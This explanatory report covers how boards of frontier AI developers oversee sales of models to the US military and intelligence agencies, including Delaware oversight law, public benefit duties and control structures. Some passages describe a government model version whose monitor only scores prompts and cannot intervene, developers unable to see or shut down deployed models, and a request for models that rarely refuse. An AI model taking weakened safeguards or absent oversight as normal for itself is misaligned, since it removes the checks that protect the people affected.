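# Board Oversight of Frontier AI in Defense and Intelligence Work

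## How frontier models reach defense and intelligence customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models. Developers train them on very large amounts of text and other data until they can answer questions, write software, summarize documents and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks with little supervision. The companies that build these models now sell them to the US military and US intelligence agencies, and the companies' boards of directors have to oversee that business. Part of the work takes place on classified networks, where the developer may be unable to see how the customer uses its model.

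Most public information concerns four developers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and Anthropic (Claude). SpaceX now owns xAI, and the government cut off Anthropic in 2026. The developers' main defense customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its staff often use a model through a platform partner, meaning a contractor or cloud company that offers the model inside its own product. One such partner is Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that supplies the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence.

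### What the customers use the models for

The documented uses run from office work to active operations. Pentagon staff use a general portal, GenAI.mil, for back-office functions and similar tasks, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). In Maven, the Pentagon used Claude to analyze intelligence data before switching to other models, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products then in use in US military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

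Such reports establish that a model was present in an operation, but not what it contributed to any particular decision. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Pentagon of failing to tell Congress or the public how it uses the tools at all (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Some contract records became public after the news site The Intercept sued for them (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

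The Pentagon has been more open about the freedom it wants. By February 2026 it was pressing four leading developers to permit "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). This is evidence of what the Pentagon wants permission to do, but directors can't conclude from it that the Pentagon has used the models in these ways.

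### Commercial models and government versions

Intelligence analysts may use a different model from the one a company sells to the public. The most detailed account of the differences is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Much of the technical evidence in the order came from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut it.

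The court described three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic first trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It then runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Finally, its usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. The first two layers are part of the safety stack, the engineering term for the technical safeguards around a model.

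Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only some of this protection. A limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene in what the model does, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is also looser. As of January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A company's red lines are the uses it says it will not permit, such as these two.

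Government customers have practical reasons to want a separate version of a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's mission. The Pentagon has asked for something similar on a larger scale. It wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The request does not prove that OpenAI delivered such a model, but it means a board cannot assume that a briefing on the commercial product also describes the military one.

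### One deployment from end to end

The best publicly documented deployment is Claude Gov as the Pentagon used it before the February 2026 break. Other suppliers' arrangements may differ. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary from one Pentagon system to another.

The chain starts with the board of directors, the group that shareholders (or sometimes another body) elect to supervise a company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the most important decisions and monitors how the business is doing. Management, which consists of the chief executive and the officers and employees under them, runs the company from day to day. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers two appointments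 that illustrate the difference. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and so became one of the people who supervise the whole company. Dan Driscoll, who was secretary of the Army until September 2026, joined the staff in November as a senior counselor. He advises OpenAI's partners on national security and has no vote on the board's decisions.

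A board can decide whether the company should do military work and which limits it will insist on, but it depends largely on executives for information. In the Anthropic negotiations that the district court describes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. Amodei and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, also met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in person. A director who took no part in those exchanges would have had to rely on colleagues' accounts of them.

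Management turns the company's limits into a usage policy, which takes effect through a contract. For Claude Gov, it was the platform partners who agreed to the policy, so the limits reached the military through a third company. When Michael later wrote about the terms that governed the Pentagon's use, he referred to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", the company holding the main contract with the department. The limits were also purely contractual. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

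Anthropic's role in putting the model on a Pentagon system ended when it handed the model to the department or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then ran security tests and their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not perform or supervise these tests, but it responded to feedback and requests. The customer's side decided whether a model was fit for operational use, and it knew more than the developer about how the model behaved in the tests that informed that decision.

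To support classified projects, a company needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it may have access to classified information. Anthropic obtained one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. Even with this clearance, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once it was on the classified network. The model also could not drift or update itself, since Anthropic would have had to train a new one and send it through the same testing. This matters to a board because the company could not interfere with a military operation, one of the Pentagon's stated fears, but also could not detect or stop a breach of its own policy.

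At the end of the chain, an analyst or officer types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it under military orders and the law. Anthropic did not claim a say at this stage. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company did learn something about operations through informal channels, which can remain when formal ones are closed but are a weak substitute for a reporting line. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one operation while talking to a vendor of operational support software to the Pentagon. It is unclear from the government's record whether the concern was about reliability, legality or morality, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

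### From first use to the present suppliers

- 2024: US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson later described it as the first model on classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).
- March 2025: the Pentagon starts using Claude Gov through partner platforms.
- July 2025: the Pentagon chooses Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. Anthropic's agreement runs for two years and is worth up to $200 million.
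- December 2025: the Pentagon opens GenAI.mil.
- February 27, 2026: after Anthropic refuses to drop its two red lines, President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announces a deal for classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).
- May 1, 2026: the Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies to supply its classified networks.
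- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil.
- October 2026: the BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Most Pentagon employees encounter frontier models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified system open to service members, civilian staff and contractors. They can use the military's own version of ChatGPT there for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. The Pentagon controls what goes on the portal and when. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's arrival in February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but users did not get access until the end of August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls months of security testing.

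In May, the Pentagon counted 1.3 million people who had used GenAI.mil. Harper reports that the number had reached 1.7 million by September, and that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI nearly every day. OpenAI's announcement described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but that is roughly the size of the whole workforce. Even frequent use can be shallow. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could match four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil had no connection to the official's inbox.

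Classified work takes place on separate networks, which the Pentagon sorts by "impact level". Level 6 holds information up to secret, the middle of the three main US classification levels, and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). As of December 2026, the Pentagon's latest published list of suppliers for both levels is in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May, which names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google develop their own frontier models, while Amazon Web Services and Oracle are chiefly cloud companies. Microsoft sells both cloud services and AI software. NVIDIA is best known for chips, and DW, the German broadcaster, describes Reflection as a startup that makes open-source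 AI.

An agreement to supply a network also doesn't prove that a given model is running on it. The strongest public evidence of actual use concerns Maven. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that its users had moved to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok, and that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. The change was still incomplete after the six months Hegseth had allowed for it, which suggests how deeply embedded one supplier's model had become. Michael called the earlier dependence on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Later that month a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

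The intelligence agencies' position is harder to establish. The Pentagon's list covers only the department's own networks, so it leaves out separate agencies such as the CIA. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but the district court cited news reports from April 2026 that it had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, weeks after Hegseth had ordered the company's products out.

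## What directors owe under corporate law

Directors who approve defense work are accountable for it mainly under the corporate law of the state where their company is incorporated. For most frontier developers that state is Delaware, although SpaceX has been a Texas corporation since 2024. Delaware directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the company's benefit rather than their own or someone else's. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

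Enforcement of these duties falls mostly to shareholders, who can bring a derivative suit. A shareholder then sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The Pentagon cannot enforce the duties, and neither can victims of a military strike, even if a model helped pick the target. Because the board normally controls the company's lawsuits, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or allege specific facts showing that the directors could not consider the request impartially. Shareholders commonly argue that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Judges therefore decide many of these cases on the written complaint, before any trial.

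### Decisions that courts will not second-guess

The business judgment rule will usually protect directors who decide to sell a model to the Pentagon, or decide not to, because courts applying it look at how directors reached a decision and not at whether it was wise. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding directors liable, so long as they followed a rational process or made a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. He argued that diversified investors want companies to take risks, and that directors would take fewer if they had to pay for losses whenever a judge thought a decision imprudent. He added that shareholders who want better judgment can elect other directors.

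The business judgment rule protects directors whether they accept or refuse an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. A board that refuses may lose the customer, as Anthropic did when it kept its two red lines. Either choice could cost the company a great deal, but the size of a loss does not make the decision a breach of duty. The protection weakens if directors have a conflict of interest, such as a large stake in the platform partner that would win the work, and it does not cover a board that never considered the matter.

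Directors do not have to investigate everything themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects those who rely in good faith on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. In *Caremark*, experts had told the directors of a health care company that its payments to doctors were contestable but lawful. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud, but Chancellor Allen saw no evidence that the directors had been unreasonable to rely on the advice.

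A board considering an intelligence contract could rely on a legal opinion in the same way, as long as the lawyers had accurate facts. If executives told counsel that a model would only translate foreign documents, but the directors knew it would also search Americans' messages, the opinion would not protect them.

### Exculpation and bad faith

Even careless directors rarely pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware statute lets a company's charter, its founding document, exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, though the duty still exists. Lawyers call this exculpation. Since 2022, the statute has also allowed a narrower exemption for senior officers, which does not cover derivative suits.

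An exculpation clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) explained for the Delaware Supreme Court that bad faith is more culpable than gross negligence, which is enough to breach the duty of care. He repeated three examples of bad faith from an earlier case about Disney. Directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the company's best interests, intend to violate the law, or deliberately fail to act when they know they have a duty to.

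Holland made good faith part of the duty of loyalty, though lawyers had sometimes described it as a third duty alongside care and loyalty. Directors with nothing to gain personally can therefore be disloyal if they knowingly neglect their responsibilities. Allen had treated a failure to monitor the company as a possible breach of care, which an exculpation clause would cover. After *Stone*, a director who fails at oversight in bad faith can owe damages regardless of the charter's terms. But shareholders have to show what the directors knew, which is much harder than showing that they were careless.

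### How the duty of oversight developed

Most decisions in a large company never reach the board. An engineer who loosens a safeguard for a military customer could create a legal problem without any director having voted on the change. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors had no duty to run a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing by employees unless they had cause for suspicion. Read broadly, the decision allowed directors to wait until problems were brought to them.

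Allen rejected that reading in *Caremark*. The company had about 7,000 employees and 90 branches, and prosecutors had accused it of paying doctors to refer Medicare and Medicaid patients, which federal law prohibits. It paid the government and private parties about $250 million. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for bringing them timely information, including about its compliance with the law. But he left the level of detail to the board's judgment and accepted that even a sensible system will miss some violations.

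The decision stated a principle but won little for shareholders. Allen was deciding whether to approve a settlement, and he called the claims "extremely weak" because Caremark had internal contract guidelines, outside audits and an ethics hotline. The settlement created a new compliance committee, but the directors paid nothing.

Ten years later, *Stone* turned the principle into two tests for liability:

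- **No reporting system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Warnings knowingly ignored.** The company had a system, but the directors consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. In practice, shareholders usually try to prove this by pointing to "red flags", warnings that reached the board and that it disregarded.

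Under either test, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

*Stone* shows how demanding this standard is. AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit concluded that the bank's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won, because they had approved compliance policies, a 19-person department monitored transactions, a compliance officer briefed the board every year, and the audit committee reviewed the program every quarter. Holland wrote that the shareholders were equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

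In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a lower court and allowed a shareholder claim that directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell had failed to oversee food safety. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak that investigators traced to the company's plants. Managers had been receiving test results positive for listeria for years, but board minutes from before the recall recorded only one discussion of food safety, when an executive reported that an audit had gone well. No board committee covered the subject, and management was not required to report on it regularly. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company whose business was making ice cream.

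An AI company's directors might try a defense like the one Blue Bell's directors raised in *Marchand*. They pointed out that the company had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and that management regularly told the board about operations. The court replied that the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following certain rules, not that the board had tried to monitor safety itself. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors could not rely only on the Pentagon testing models before using them, or on executives mentioning the defense business at board meetings.

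The two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show the difference a reporting system can make. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the first case go forward under both tests. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two crashes. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to set up an independent board committee on aerospace safety.

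In January 2024 a door plug blew out of another Boeing plane in flight. Shareholders sued again, this time citing "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Vice Chancellor Zurn dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). By then the board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The board had received many reports about manufacturing problems and management's efforts to fix them. Zurn concluded that none of these reports warned the directors that the company was continuing to break the law or was at risk of "serious corporate trauma", so the directors had no duty to step in. Much of the board's defense relied on reforms from the first case, though those reforms had not prevented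 another serious failure.

Officers owe a duty of oversight too. The Delaware Court of Chancery held this in January 2023 in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), which involved a claim that the company's head of human resources had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop (Latham & Watkins, *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*, 2023). Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023) notes that an officer's duty may be narrower than a director's, which covers the whole business. In an AI company, the head of government sales would be responsible for warnings about those sales, and the general counsel for legal warnings more broadly.

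That executive might be the only person at the company whom a platform partner tells about a problem, so the officers' duty helps word of the problem reach the board. However, the court dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' lawsuit against both officers and directors that March, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports.

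### Why most oversight claims fail

Allen described the oversight claim as possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. The main obstacle is showing bad faith. Shareholders must describe specific facts about what directors knew or deliberately avoided learning, usually before they can question anyone under oath. They often rely on board minutes and presentations obtained through a formal request to the company. If those records show a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors, a claim that the board had no oversight system usually fails. A claim that directors ignored warnings requires a document connecting them to the particular problem, and a general report that a risk exists is not enough.

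Courts also avoid judging how well a reporting system worked. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court explicitly asked only whether the board had tried to set one up. A board could therefore satisfy the test with a mediocre committee that meets on schedule and reads what management sends it. Allen defended a standard that makes directors hard to hold liable, arguing that it encourages capable people to serve while still giving them an incentive to act in good faith. This defense is reasonable for ordinary businesses, but less reassuring when the people harmed by weak oversight are not shareholders, as in much military work.

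Some oversight claims do survive a motion to dismiss. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) describes a resurgence of oversight litigation, including a series of rulings in 2023 that made it easier to hold individual decision-makers accountable. A case involving the drug company Teligent survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). In January 2026, a case concerning sexual misconduct also survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). Such a ruling does not establish that anyone did wrong, but it gives shareholders access to evidence and puts pressure on directors to settle. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement came after a court denied a motion to dismiss.

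Oversight trials are so rare that observers disagree about which was the first. In September 2026, Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers, which opened in July 2025, was perhaps the first oversight trial involving a director of a public company. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes the Blue Bell case, whose trial ended in March 2026, as the first. The article called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting had drawn skepticism from the court.

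### Legal risk and business risk

Allen's description of a good information system covered both legal compliance and business performance. In practice, oversight liability has centered on illegality. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and a Delaware court dismissed the oversight claim that followed. Businesses take risks, and a court that held directors liable for underestimating one would in effect be reviewing their business judgment. Zurn's reference to "serious corporate trauma" leaves some room for liability when directors ignore a warning about a disaster that would not be illegal, but they are far more likely to be liable for ignoring a warning that the company is breaking the law.

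For an AI company, business risk includes employees resigning over a military contract, customers leaving, or the Pentagon switching suppliers. Directors may decide that the revenue justifies these risks, but they may not approve an illegal act because its profits would exceed the likely fine. In 2011, in litigation over Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine had exploded the year before, killing 29 people, the Delaware Court of Chancery stated that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly having it break the law for profit, even if they sincerely believe shareholders would benefit.

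This rule applies to decisions as well as to neglect. In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Rhee lists knowing violation of law as a form of corporate bad faith separate from failures of oversight. A board with an excellent reporting system would still breach its duty if it learned from the system that a contract was illegal and then voted to continue it.

### Laws that could apply to defense work

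The directors' exposure therefore depends on which laws an AI company could itself break. If an agency uses a model illegally, the company has not necessarily broken the law too. The board should ask whether the company took part, knowingly helped, or made false statements about its own role.

**Surveillance.** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act makes it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance under color of law without authorization, and the federal Wiretap Act prohibits most interception of private communications without consent or a court order. Both apply most directly to whoever carries out the surveillance. A developer that hands over a model and never sees the data is less likely to violate them than one whose engineers help run the system. Some analysis of Americans' data may also be legal, such as when an agency buys the data from a commercial broker. A company's red line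 against mass surveillance can therefore prohibit more than any statute does, so a customer may breach its agreement with the company without breaking the law.

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, and insiders can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. An AI company might violate the act by certifying that a model met a security requirement, when staff knew it had failed, and then billing the Pentagon for it. This may be the most practical risk for boards because the evidence is inside the company, which can check what its sales team told the military about a model even if it cannot see how the military uses it.

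**Ethics and disclosure.** A standard clause in federal procurement requires many contractors to have a written code of conduct. They must also tell the government when they have credible evidence of certain crimes, including fraud and bribery, or of a False Claims Act violation connected with the contract. If a contractor's leaders knowingly fail to disclose this evidence, an agency can bar the company from future work for that failure, separately from any penalty for the violation itself. The requirements are lighter for sellers of commercial products, and prototype agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules may not contain the clause, so directors need to find out which terms their company has signed.

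**Abuses abroad.** This risk shrank in 2026. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government identify and persecute them for their religious beliefs. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreigners had used to bring human rights cases in U.S. courts, and one also relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act.

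On June 23 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, and 8-1 that the torture act does not cover aiding and abetting, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) concludes that the decision largely closes off lawsuits against companies for aiding human rights abuses. But the decision covered only private suits under those two statutes, so it does not protect a company that violates federal criminal law or another country's law.

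If a military system injures someone because of a design flaw, the supplier may be able to use the government contractor defense. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

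The defense fits a commercial language model awkwardly because the developer makes most of the design choices before the military is involved. It would fit better if the Pentagon had specified a particular change, such as removing certain refusals, and had approved the result. Even then, the defense would apply only if the developer had disclosed the dangers it knew about. It protects against injury claims, but it does not excuse fraud or illegal surveillance or prevent shareholders from suing directors for bad faith.

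### Three boards and the same misuse

Suppose three Delaware companies each supply a model to an intelligence agency through a platform partner, and each company's engineers help maintain the system. At each company, an employee learns from the partner that the agency is using the model to compile profiles of Americans from their private messages. The companies have identical charters, which contain an exculpation clause.

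At Company A, the employee tells a sales manager, who tells no one else. No committee covers government work, the board has no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requires executives to pass on legal concerns. The directors learn of the profiles from a newspaper a year later. Shareholders would argue that the board had no reporting system, and the case would resemble *Marchand*. The outcome would depend on how central this work was to the company. If defense contracts made up much of its business, the claim might survive a motion to dismiss. If the contract was minor and the board received regular compliance reports on the rest of the company, the directors would have a good argument that they had made the effort the law requires.

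Company B has a board committee on government work, and the report reaches it within a week. The committee hires outside lawyers, gives them all the facts it has, and asks the agency for its legal basis. The lawyers advise that the practice is open to challenge but probably lawful. The directors discuss the likely harm to the company's reputation and the staff who may leave, then vote to continue with a review every three months. Two years later a court rules that the surveillance was illegal, and the company pays a large settlement. The directors would probably owe nothing, because they made an informed decision in good faith and relied on experts, as Caremark's directors had, and a mistake about a contested legal question does not amount to intending to break the law.

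Company C's board also hears of the profiles quickly. Its general counsel warns in a memo that the agency has no court orders, that the surveillance violates a federal statute, and that the company's engineers are taking part in it. Because the contract is due for renewal soon, the directors put the memo aside and never return to it, so they have knowingly ignored a warning. If the minutes showed instead that the directors had voted to continue because the contract was worth more than the probable fine, they would have broken the rule from the Massey litigation. The exculpation clause would not help them in either case.

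Shareholders of Company C would still have to show that the board's conduct had caused the company a loss. Fines and lost contracts would count, but the company had also earned money from the illegal work. *Conceptualizing Caremark* identifies policy questions raised by the revival of oversight suits, including how to calculate damages when a company profits from skirting regulations.

Company B may have harmed the Americans in the agency's files as much as Company C did. Delaware law distinguishes the two boards by what the directors knew and whether they tried to act properly.

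### Does every AI deployment trigger the duty?

Law firms now often present AI as an oversight problem for boards. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* uses *Caremark* to describe what directors owe when their company adopts AI. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that AI makes errors users may not notice, and that a poorly informed decision could, in the worst case, lead to credible claims against directors. Readers could easily conclude from such advice that every AI deployment triggers the duty of oversight.

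Under the case law, directors' duty of oversight exists whether or not their company uses AI, and it concerns the company's information system as a whole. Adopting an AI tool does not create a new duty. *Marchand* required reporting on "central compliance risks", and under *Caremark* directors do not need detailed knowledge of every part of the business. An accounting firm whose staff use a model to draft emails has a risk to manage, but its board may reasonably leave that to management. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) applies the same two tests from *Stone* to AI, with a closer inquiry where *Marchand* calls for one.

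Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim based on AI risk. They add that it can be hard to tell why a model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. That difficulty could help directors in court, because a warning that nobody could interpret is poor evidence of bad faith, but it would not help a board that had never asked for reports.

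Unlike the accounting firm, a frontier developer sells models as its main product, as Blue Bell did with ice cream, so a serious legal failure in how it builds or sells them could threaten the whole company. The comparison with Blue Bell is weaker for military use. Food safety law imposed detailed requirements on Blue Bell, whereas few statutes specify what a developer must do about a customer's use of its model. Defense revenue may also be small next to commercial revenue.

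Even when a contract brings in little revenue, directors might reasonably treat compliance on it as central, because a fraud finding could cost the company all of its federal business. A developer with substantial defense work would be unwise to have no board-level reporting on the laws that apply to it. But the Delaware cases don't require directors to approve each deployment or ensure that the military never misuses a model.

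## Who controls the boards of AI companies

Directors have wide freedom to accept or refuse defense work, so whether a company takes it depends largely on who chose the directors and who can remove them. Boards usually let executives sign contracts, but they can require a board vote on a particular deal, refuse it, or tell management to withdraw later. Withdrawing early may breach the contract. Shareholders do not vote on ordinary sales contracts, but they can elect different directors or pass resolutions, which are usually advisory.

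| Company | Who elects the directors | Public benefit corporation? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects the majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest | Yes |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation elects all of them | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders, with two founders holding just over half of the votes | No |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, none of whom has control | No |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes | No |
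| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding a majority of the votes | No |

### What the balancing duty requires

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

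The statute does not rank these interests. When balancing them, directors meet their duties if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. If an agency uses Claude to search an American's messages, that person may be among those the company materially affects, but the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company's stock or, if the stock trades on a national exchange, 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

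Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites a Reuters story from before the listing that put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2 percent of the company would have been worth $30 billion.

Such a suit may be hard to win. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, so a charter can protect directors from paying damages. That leaves shareholders mainly with the hope of a court order. Delaware courts have rarely had to apply the balancing duty, and none of the few public benefit corporations already publicly traded was close to Anthropic's size.

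### Does the duty favor refusing or accepting?

Public benefit status protects a board that refuses a profitable military contract, although the business judgment rule already protects most refusals. A conventional board has to connect its decision to shareholders' interests, for instance by predicting that other customers would leave. The directors of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, could record that they refused because the contract would expose Americans to mass surveillance, even if they expected shareholders to lose money.

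The extra protection of a public benefit charter would matter most if someone tried to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that the directors' duties would have required them to accept a bid so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that result, and could help an AI company's board turn down a high offer from a defense contractor that planned to drop the company's red lines.

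The same duty protects a board that accepts the contract. Directors could decide that better intelligence will spare civilians, or that a democratic government should have the most capable model available. Other people may disagree strongly, but a reasonable director could hold either view about what benefits humanity in the long term. The contract also affects soldiers whom the model might protect. A court would probably not replace the board's weighing of these interests with its own.

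A board that accepted the work would be at greater risk if its records mentioned only revenue, because it would not have balanced revenue against other interests. The same is true of a board that refused without considering the cost to shareholders. The duty to balance affects what directors should discuss and record more than what they decide.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's stock less because of its public benefit status, particularly if the issue became prominent again, as it arguably had during the Pentagon dispute. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was such a test, but the company did not yet have public shareholders.

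### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control of its board between a trust and its founders. It explained the arrangement in its prospectus, which describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. The October version (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and the November amendment describe the same basic structure.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on general shareholder matters. That majority is four of the seven seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later.

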